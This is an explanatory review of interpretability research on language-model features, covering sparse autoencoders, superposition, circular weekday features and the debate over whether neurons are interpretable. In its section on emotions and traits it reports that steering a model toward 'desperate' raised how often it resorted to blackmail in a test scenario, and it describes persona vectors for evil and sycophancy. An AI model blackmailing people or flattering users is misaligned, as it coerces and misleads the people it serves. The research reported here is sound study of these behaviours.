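Steering the model by holding the latent at a high value made it invent an error message for a program without bugs. When the latent was held at a large negative value, the model predicted what a faulty program would have printed without the bug. If the prompt also ended with the symbol for a new line of input, the model rewrote the code to remove the bug, though this result depended on details of the prompt.

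Another latent tracked functions that add numbers. It fired on the name "bar" when the program defined "bar" as addition, and also when "bar" called another function that did the adding. It stayed inactive when "bar" multiplied instead. The name is the same in each case, so the latent must depend on how the program defines it. Activating the latent on unrelated code made the model behave as if the code called for an addition.

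Templeton and colleagues tested the bridge latent and three others in detail because their meanings were easy to state, and they say that these four aren't representative. They also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. The latents were easier to interpret on average, which supports the method but doesn't mean that most latents are as clear as the bridge latent.

The researchers found it easier to measure whether a concept is present when its latent fires than whether the latent fires every time the concept occurs. Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them. Common concepts were much more likely to have a latent than rare ones. The team estimated that finding a latent dedicated to a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion active latents.

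A model can have information even when no single latent is dedicated to it. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City.

Brinkmann and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 comparison on open models in which sparse autoencoders were worse at steering than simpler methods such as differences of means. This doesn't refute the steering examples from Claude, but it means that successful steering isn't a reason to prefer a latent over a direction found with labels.

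### Emotions and character traits

Claude 3 Sonnet also had a latent for inner conflict, with latents for guilt, reluctance and difficult trade-offs nearby. Such a latent responds to text about a state of mind, so it isn't evidence that the model is in that state.

Sofroniew and colleagues covered emotions more systematically. They found directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and also used them to steer the model. In a test scenario, adding the direction for "desperate" made the model resort to blackmail more often, and adding the one for "calm" made it do so less often. This is evidence that representations of emotion concepts influence what the model writes, but it doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

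The researchers tried 171 words, but the study doesn't establish that the model has 171 separate emotion concepts. A difference of averages produces a direction for any word, even if the model treats it as a synonym of another. There is stronger evidence for the broad contrast between pleasant and unpleasant, which has appeared in many models since the sentiment unit of 2017. The ablation test in *Nine Emotion Centroids* also supports it.

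The blackmail result is compatible with Fomin and colleagues' negative finding about emotion readings in Gemma 3 27B, because pushing a model strongly towards desperation can cause blackmail even if ordinary variation in desperation doesn't predict which runs will end in blackmail.

Persona vectors are directions for character traits rather than passing emotions. Chen, Arditi and colleagues described them in *Persona Vectors* (2025), mainly for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. In their method, a language model turns a written description of a trait into pairs of opposing instructions, such as to be evil or to be helpful. The model under study then answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction, and the vector is the difference between its average activations in the two cases.

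Adding the vector for a trait such as sycophancy made Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B show that trait more strongly, even without an instruction to show it. Training a model on new data also moved its activations along these vectors, and models whose activations moved further tended to show more of the trait afterwards. This is useful evidence that the vectors are general, because the change came from training examples rather than an instruction to behave badly. Another language model scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, so the results depend on what that model rates as evil or sycophantic. The 512 concepts that Beaglehole and his colleagues found also include moods and personas.

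### How labels and examples shape the list

The list of known features reflects what researchers could label. Brinkmann and colleagues studied grammatical properties that linguists had annotated in at least six languages. Gurnee and Tegmark used places from English Wikipedia with at least 5,000 page views. The emotion study began with English words. All three studies would miss a property that matters to a model but has no name in linguistics, geography or everyday speech. Brinkmann and colleagues think models probably use different concepts from ours, in which case a familiar label may only approximate what the model represents.

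Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, but people still choose which latents to write about. A latent for a famous bridge is easy to recognize, and a model that claims to be the bridge is memorable. Summaries rarely include latents that fire on an odd mixture of contexts, because these are harder to recognize and remember. Reported features are also biased toward common concepts, which are more likely to get a latent.

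Allowing for these biases, the best-supported abstract features are grammatical properties, locations and dates of well-known things, the truth of simple factual statements, and the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant. Most of these have support from several methods or research groups, usually on open models that others can test. The evidence for individual latents in Claude 3 Sonnet is convincing, but outsiders can't repeat the experiments because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. The evidence is weakest for a single direction that represents truth in general, and for treating each named emotion or trait as a separate feature. The table lists the main result for each kind of feature.

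| Kind of feature | Study | Models | Method | Main number | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Brinkmann and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Aya 23 8B | Sparse autoencoders and probes | Probe accuracy of 61% after ablating shared latents (Llama 3) | Decoding, and changed translations |
| Places and dates | Gurnee and Tegmark | Llama 2, Pythia | Linear probes | R² of 0.91 for places in the world (Llama 2 70B) | Decoding, and interventions on a few neurons |
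| Truth of simple statements | Marks and Tegmark | Llama 2 | Differences of means and probes | Effects of 0.85 and 0.97 on the model's verdict (13B) | Decoding and intervention |
| Truth of harder statements | Poulis and colleagues | Llama 3, Gemma 2 | Linear probes | AUROC of 0.57 from two-city to five-city statements (Llama 3.1 8B) | Decoding only |
| Entities and situations | Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Sparse autoencoders | Latents for about 60% of London boroughs | Responses to text and images, and steering of selected latents |
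| Emotion concepts | Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Differences of averages | 171 emotion words tried | Decoding and steering |
| Character traits | Chen, Arditi and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Differences of means | Three main traits | Decoding and steering |

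## What form do features take inside the model?

Linear probes, differences of means and sparse autoencoders all describe features as directions, whether or not the model organizes its information that way, so the studies above can't settle what form features take. One view is that each feature is a direction and that these directions can overlap. Another is that some features are circles or other shapes that take up several dimensions. A third view, which regained support in 2026, is that the model's own MLP neurons are meaningful units.

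### One direction per feature

The linear representation hypothesis states that a model's layers store features linearly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, write this as

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where h is the activation, zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its direction. The features themselves can depend on the text in complicated ways, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A model may need many layers to work out that a review is sarcastic, but if the hypothesis holds, it records the result by adding a multiple of one vector. This format would be convenient for the model, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step.

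The hypothesis combines two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first is that a feature can be changed linearly, meaning that adding a multiple of aᵢ to the activation strengthens feature i without changing the others. The second is that it can be read linearly, meaning that there is a vector bᵢ whose dot product with h is close to zᵢ. Park and colleagues (2023) had already defined linearity separately for reading a concept and for changing it. Garg and colleagues show that aᵢ and bᵢ can point in quite different directions.

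Suppose the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" is (0.8, 0.6). These overlap a lot, but the reading vectors (1, −1.33) for "cat" and (0, 1.67) for "happy" separate the features perfectly, because each is at right angles to the other feature's direction. A text with a cat strength of 2 and a happy strength of 1 has the activation (2.8, 0.6), which gives readings of 2 and 1. However, steering with a reading vector also changes the other feature. Adding the cat direction, (1, 0), raises "cat" by 1 and doesn't affect "happy", but adding the cat reading vector, (1, −1.33), raises "cat" by 2.8 and lowers "happy" by 2.2. Something similar may explain why Marks and Tegmark's trained truth probe was about as accurate as their difference of means but had much less effect on the model's verdict.

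The hypothesis also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the directions. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* notes in a comment that linearity and interpretability are logically independent. A model could store everything linearly in features that nobody can interpret, or store interpretable features in a more complicated format.

### More features than dimensions

If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 4,096 numbers could store only 4,096 features. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to see whether they would get around this limit through superposition. Each network received a list x of artificial features, compressed it into a shorter list h = Wx, and tried to recover the original as

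x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each feature was zero some or most of the time and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss was squared error, with more weight on the features the researchers designated as more important.

In one set of networks, 20 features had to pass through 5 numbers. When the features were always active, the networks kept the 5 most important and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features active less often, the networks began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, at first by putting two features on the same line, pointing in opposite directions.

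Two features can share a single number with little error if they are rarely active. Suppose a network has one number in which to store two equally important features, each active with probability p, independently of the other. If it stores only the first and always guesses the average value of the second, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. It could instead store the difference, h = x₁ − x₂, and recover the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This causes errors only when both are active, so the expected loss is p²/3. If both features are always active, the loss is 0.33 with sharing and 0.08 with only one stored. If each is active 1% of the time, storing only one gives a loss of 0.0033, about a hundred times the loss from sharing. Sharing depends on the ReLU, because without it the estimate of the second feature would be negative whenever the first was active alone.

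So ordinary training can produce superposition. Elhage and colleagues say it's very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks, where nobody has specified the features in advance.

Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions d a layer needs to store m features when at most k of them are active at once. If later layers can use any method to recover the features' strengths, d proportional to k log(m/k) is enough, by a classical result. If later layers can use only dot products, Garg and colleagues prove that d proportional to k² log m is enough and that d can't be much smaller. Because m appears only inside a logarithm in both cases, a larger model with modestly more dimensions per layer has room for far more features. Doubling k, however, roughly doubles the required dimensions when any method is allowed and quadruples them when only dot products are.

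The square comes from interference. When bᵢ reads feature i, every other active feature j adds an error of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ). With k features active at strengths of at most 1, the total error stays below ε if each dot product is below ε/k. Random directions of length 1 in d dimensions typically have dot products of about 1/√d, so d must grow in proportion to k²/ε². The factor log m appears because the limit must hold for every pair of the m features. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a constant and a nonlinear function to the reading, as a neuron does, doesn't increase the capacity much.

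These results show what is possible, not what a model has learned. They also require accurate readings for every combination of k features, and Garg and colleagues focus mainly on k at most of the order of log m. In practice, k may be larger. For example, He and colleagues aimed for 80 or 160 active latents per activation, while the natural logarithm of the number of latents in their largest dictionaries is only about 11. If models have this many features active at once, their readings may have to be inaccurate for some combinations.

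In real models, overlap is easiest to demonstrate for the vectors that represent tokens. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes work by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore on the output layers of four families of open models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. The overlap between token vectors was inversely proportional to the model's width. Some overlap was inevitable, since tens of thousands of tokens have to share a few thousand dimensions. The more informative result is that the models represented all the tokens, even the rare ones. But tokens aren't abstract features, and the result doesn't show whether a single MLP neuron combines unrelated concepts.

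### Circles for days and months

A direction is a natural way to store something that can be stronger or weaker, such as how favourable a review is. It suits the days of the week less well, because a straight line from Monday to Sunday would put those two neighbouring days at opposite ends.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions, then reconstructed activations from one group at a time. For some groups, the reconstructed activations for the days of the week formed a ring in calendar order, as did those for the months.

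A ring makes calendar arithmetic easy. If Monday is at 0 degrees and each day adds 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, then the position of day n is

(cos(360°n/7), sin(360°n/7)).

Moving forward some number of days is a rotation. Saturday is at 257.1 degrees, and four more days bring the angle to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the angle for Wednesday. On a straight line, the same sum would go past the end of the week.

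Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the rings by asking questions such as which day is two days from Monday, and the equivalent for months. This is called modular arithmetic because the count starts again after 7 or 12. When they moved an activation in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B from one day's position on the ring to another's, the answers changed accordingly. This is much stronger evidence that the models use the rings than a picture of a ring is.

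A ring is consistent with the formula for h above. Its two coordinates are directions, and a linear probe can read each one. But neither coordinate is a concept on its own. The horizontal coordinate has nearly the same value for Tuesday and Sunday, so identifying a day requires both. Whether the ring counts as linear therefore depends on whether the feature is the day or the pair of coordinates.

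A sparse autoencoder can easily obscure such a shape. It could describe the ring with four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, but most days would then need two active latents. With seven latents, one for each day, a single active latent is enough. If all the directions have length 1, the L1 penalty for Tuesday is about 1.4λ with four latents and λ with seven, so training pushes the autoencoder towards seven. The dictionary then contains "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, with nothing to show that they form a ring. Engels and colleagues could recover the ring because they examined groups of latents together.

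Researchers at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, expect such shapes to be common. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* argues that models' internal structure reflects structure in the world, where colours form a wheel and families form trees. In *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, discusses a method that recovers whole subspaces without labels. In a vision model, a rabbit took up a few dimensions instead of one, with the ears in one place and the face in another. These examples come from the people who developed the method, and it is harder to find evidence that the model uses a shape than to find a striking picture of one.

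### The return of the neuron

Elhage and colleagues expected features to line up with neurons in some cases, because an MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. But they thought superposition often prevents this. By 2023, Bricken and colleagues were training sparse autoencoders on a model's MLP neurons because most neurons seemed uninterpretable.

Arora and colleagues, whose test of verb agreement needed about 200 neurons, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, so explaining a behaviour doesn't take more neurons than latents. This removes much of the supposed advantage of replacing neurons with latents, but it doesn't show that each of those neurons has a meaning a person could state.

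Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, makes that stronger claim. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped establish the opposite view. The best-known example of a polysemantic neuron came from InceptionV1, an early image model, and responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to the face of a dobermann or a snail's shell. The dobermann is a useful test because a neuron for animal faces would probably respond to it.

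Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced superposition to many researchers. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a neuron for cars that seemed to pass its information to a set of unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons would recombine these to recover the car information. When he re-examined the example, he found that nothing in the network uses that combination.

He blames the apparent disorder in InceptionV1 mainly on a poor architecture and weak tools. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things. If lack of space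 forces networks to pack concepts together arbitrarily, the smaller versions should have had more of these mixed neurons.

### Ninety percent of poles

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, explains that a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Many current models multiply two readings of the incoming activation h to get a neuron's own activation:

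activation = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h),

where g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. If the first reading is 3 and the second is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the second is −2, it is −5.7. The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second. The texts that cause the two may have little in common, so a neuron can have two jobs and still count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles had one job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one job at each end.

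Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it adds responses related to those it already has. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last responses would call the neuron polysemantic, but each step is reasonable. Under superposition, by contrast, a network groups things because they rarely occur together, so one can infer almost nothing about them from the grouping.

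Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes another example from the essay. A neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses, which turned out to contain "pr" words once decoded. This explanation is convincing because the decoded text could easily have contained something else. Other explanations are harder to test, because almost any two things have some connection and a person or language model that keeps looking will probably find one.

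The essay acknowledges that its main figure depends on such judgments. The share changes with how weak an activation the researchers count. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to steam engines and to stories about other voyages. The share also changes with what they treat as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one or two. The audit can also make related jobs look unrelated. Its tool looked only at earlier text, so it missed that one of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated jobs was to detect that "boat" comes next. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, Cammarata puts the share that aren't arbitrary mixtures at about 97%.

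Many readers compared the 90% with a much lower number from 2023. That year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model, interpretable by its most generous measure. The project scored how well a language model's description of each neuron predicted its activity, while the new audit counts the main jobs of each pole. A neuron with one job can easily have a poor description, so the share could rise a lot even if the neurons stayed the same.

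A better comparison uses the same model. Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. The sampling error for 500 neurons is typically only about two percentage points, so it can't explain the rise from 1.7%. But the rise reflects both better tools and a different standard for success.

### Replies and further tests

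Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard for a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His objection has force because "one main job, with related offshoots" can cover a neuron that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself". Even if the neuron's history explains that pairing, its activation is an ambiguous sign of whether a model is writing about home repairs.

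The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on people's sense of what belongs together. Five Goodfire researchers, including Cammarata, published it on 10 November. They traced which earlier parts of the model drive a neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped the neuron's activations by these connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for the overwhelming share of their effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

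Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many separate blocks of neurons called experts and runs only a few of them on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these experts to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme values, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and these were also the easiest to describe. This supports Cammarata's decision to pay less attention to weak activations.

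In one of the paper's tests, a language model used only a written description of a neuron to tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was easy because the passages where the neuron didn't fire were random text. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a language model predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could have repaired.

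The sparsity figures came from a single model, so inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons in all four families of ordinary, or dense, models. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. These shares are much higher than the 7.8% in Tigges and colleagues' model, so the most favourable figure doesn't apply to models in general. Larger models also have so many more neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. A full explanation of a single prediction therefore has many more parts in a larger model, although each neuron may be easier to describe.

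Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron contributes instead of what makes it fire. This avoids part of the argument about unrelated inputs, because a neuron always adds the same vector, apart from its size and sign. They read these vectors with the Jacobian lens. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel, although its inputs look unrelated and an automatic description of them doesn't mention "John".

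In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Their work came from an Anthropic fellowship program, so it is support from outside Goodfire. However, the lens shows only single tokens, so it could miss what a neuron for something like sarcasm contributes. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent something related to the fact.

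That bears on Nanda's other concern, completeness. Knowing what each neuron does may not reveal what a combination of neurons does. In Hindustan Times' account of his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026) reports that Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question. It also quotes an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure doesn't contradict the 90%, since someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron without knowing how the neurons produce an answer together.

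### Which observations would decide

The clearest evidence for arbitrary packing in neurons would be a circuit like the one Cammarata withdrew. It would need several neurons whose main functions are unrelated to a concept, and a later neuron that combines them to recover that concept. Removing the later neuron's connections to that set should destroy its response to the concept. Cammarata knows of no second published example, though few people have looked for one in large language models. Comparing single neurons with random mixtures of neurons would also help. If neurons are special, single neurons should be much easier to describe and predict than the mixtures, even when the judge doesn't know which is which.

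One can test whether a model represents weekdays as a ring or as seven separate features by looking at activations between those for the days. On a ring, the activation for "late on Monday night" should fall between Monday and Tuesday, and steering it along the arc should move the model's answers smoothly from one day to the next. If the seven directions were independent, there would be no reason to expect the model to treat points between them as times, or Sunday to be next to Monday.

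For the most part, though, the three answers can be true of the same model. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, and each adds its own vector to a residual stream of only 1,600 numbers. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, these vectors would have to overlap once there were more than 1,600 meanings. Single-meaning neurons would then produce superposition in the residual stream, where most researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders. Similarly, several neurons that each respond to one part of the week could together produce a ring of weekdays. Balsam expects researchers to need different tools for different parts of a model. He considers MLP layers fairly sparse and tractable already, but he would use a method that finds subspaces to study the residual stream and one that splits up the weights to study attention.

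## Do the recovered features come from the model or from the method?

A sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary of directions for any activations it receives, even those of a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Descriptions of the latents often scored about as well as those for trained models. A good description score is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned.

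### Autoencoders on random models

Heap and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each.

| Version | Token vectors | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomized except token vectors | Learned | Noise with the same mean and variance as the learned weights |
| Fully randomized | Noise with the same mean and variance as the learned vectors | Noise with the same mean and variance as the learned weights |
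| Before training | Pythia's initial values | Pythia's initial values |
| Control | New noise each time a token occurs | Learned |

In the control, a token such as "cat" gets a different starting vector each time it appears, so the model can't use the vector to identify the token. In the other versions, a token gets the same starting vector each time, even if that vector is arbitrary.

The researchers trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents on the residual stream. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them. To score a description, they marked tokens in a set of passages and asked Llama to identify the passages where the marked tokens had activated the latent. For the largest model, the score curves of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. On the reconstruction measures, the randomized versions were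 also broadly closer to the trained model than to the control.

The similarity was weaker in small models. The randomized versions of the 70-million-parameter model had relatively low description scores, and the gap with the trained versions narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Researchers also commonly measure how much worse a model predicts text when the autoencoder's copies replace its activations. That measure is of no use here because a random model predicts very badly with or without the copies.

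In the published examples from random models, many latents responded to a single token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". Their descriptions can make them sound abstract. In one randomized model, a latent's strongest examples were all of the word "tasks", but Llama described the latent as "Nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished".

Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that text already has a sparse structure, since most words and topics are absent from any given passage, and that random networks preserve it. Suppose the starting vectors are sums of a few feature directions, x = Dz, where z lists the features' strengths. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

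Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. The other explanation is that random layers make activations sparser than their inputs. In small experiments, the outputs of a random two-layer network looked fairly sparse even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. The researchers found some support for both explanations but did not determine which matters more.

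The range of tokens that activate a latent did distinguish the trained models. Heap and colleagues measured this range by its entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token v. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the randomized ones, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way. High entropy alone isn't a sign of learning, because the control had it too. But in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, only the trained version had latents that fired on many different tokens and also matched their descriptions. Abstract features should look like this, and a score averaged over all latents hides them.

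### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In most of their tests, which used Gemma 2 2B, they fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, the decoder's directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions of length 1) of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

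This milder version did nearly as well as a fully trained autoencoder. Its descriptions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90. It scored 0.73, compared with 0.72, on targeted edits, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

But a limit of 0.8 still allows a lot of learning. Activations in this model have 2,304 entries, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. Training can raise the similarity to about 0.6 within the limit, which may be enough to make a latent respond mainly to that feature.

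The versions with completely fixed parts are a better test, and they did worse on most measures. With a random decoder, an autoencoder explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and its score for edits was about 0.6. However, when Korznikov and colleagues classified texts with the single best latent for each concept, the random and trained decoders both scored 0.70 at one sparsity setting. An autoencoder with 73,728 latents is likely to have some that match a concept by chance, so finding one that classifies a concept fairly well is poor evidence that the model has a feature for it.

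Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and checked which ones the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common. These percentages may not apply to language models, because the artificial activations had only 100 dimensions and one active feature for every 5 dimensions, compared with about one active latent for every 14 in a Gemma dictionary with 160 active latents. Still, the experiment shows that two dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well even when one contains several times as many of the true features.

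### Two runs on the same data

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check the results against, but researchers can train the autoencoder twice, with different random starting weights, and compare the dictionaries. A latent that depends on the starting weights is at least partly a product of the method.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the latents of two such autoencoders one to one, maximizing the overall similarity between partners. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of latents were shared for an MLP layer of Pythia 160M (about 33,000 latents), and 30% for one in Llama 3 8B (131,000 latents). The threshold is fairly lenient, since two directions with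 a similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the two had an alignment of only 0.10. The proportion of unshared latents fell slowly as runs were added. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still appeared in no other run.

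In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also compared different types of autoencoder.

| Type in Gerasimov and colleagues | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
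|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |

Agreement was higher here than in Paulo and Belrose's study, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. In both studies, TopK autoencoders agreed less when they had more active latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a much steeper drop. About 64% of latents were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256.

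Stable and unstable latents also differ in what they respond to. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. They used the word "phrase" 4% of the time, compared with 32% for stable ones. Removing unstable latents affected GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents. The broader latents are more likely to reappear, which is reassuring for research on abstract features.

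An unstable latent can still reflect something in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs covered much the same part of activation space but divided it up differently. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features could point in any direction and 20 all lay in one plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but a given latent for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The ring of weekdays also lies in a plane, so different runs could divide it at different points. In such cases, the plane comes from the model, but the individual latents come partly from the method. The researchers don't claim that all unstable latents arise this way.

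They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although descriptions of the latents could still score highly. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, too many for 16,384 latents to cover. If a random model's activations contain little besides token identity, each run may cover a different selection of tokens, which could explain the drop in stability. Comparing a second run with the first can therefore identify latents that would pass if judged only by their description scores.

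Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a latent is correct, though, because every run could repeat the same mistake. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) gives an example of how an autoencoder's design shapes its dictionary. If the encoder and decoder must use the same directions, with length 1 and no added constants, training pushes the directions of latents that are active together towards right angles. Two runs with this design would agree on nearly perpendicular directions even if the model's own features overlapped.

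### Splitting and absorption

The size of a dictionary also affects which latents appear. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for the word "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. That would be an improvement, but a latent can also split into several that respond to the word itself in different contexts. The number of latents the researcher allows therefore partly determines whether a model appears to have one feature for banks or several.

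Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a latent responds to words that start with S, and a larger dictionary also has a latent for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but often only the second is, because its direction also includes the part that means "starts with S".

The L1 penalty shows why training favours absorption. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation is s + w. Two separate latents each need a strength of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single latent with the direction (s + w)/√2 needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the loss is lower with absorption. Other sparsity rules also favour using one latent instead of two.

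The model's activation for "short" still contains the first letter, and a linear probe trained on first letters could find it. If the probe responds strongly but the latent is inactive, and another active latent points partly in the probe's direction, absorption is the likely cause. Without comparing the latent with the probe, someone could conclude that the model treats "short" differently from other words that start with S.

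Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason runs disagree, because longer training increases absorption but also made their runs agree more.

### Comparisons with labelled methods

If the latents match the concepts a model uses, they should make good inputs for a classifier, especially when labels are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B and published dictionaries. They selected the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. For comparison, they trained five ordinary kinds of classifier directly on the model's activations.

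The researchers then imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on each task and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding probes on latents to those methods slightly lowered the average test score, although the practitioner would have chosen the probes on 14 of the 113 tasks. The probes gave no meaningful advantage when training data was scarce or one class was rare, and they did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were flipped at random.

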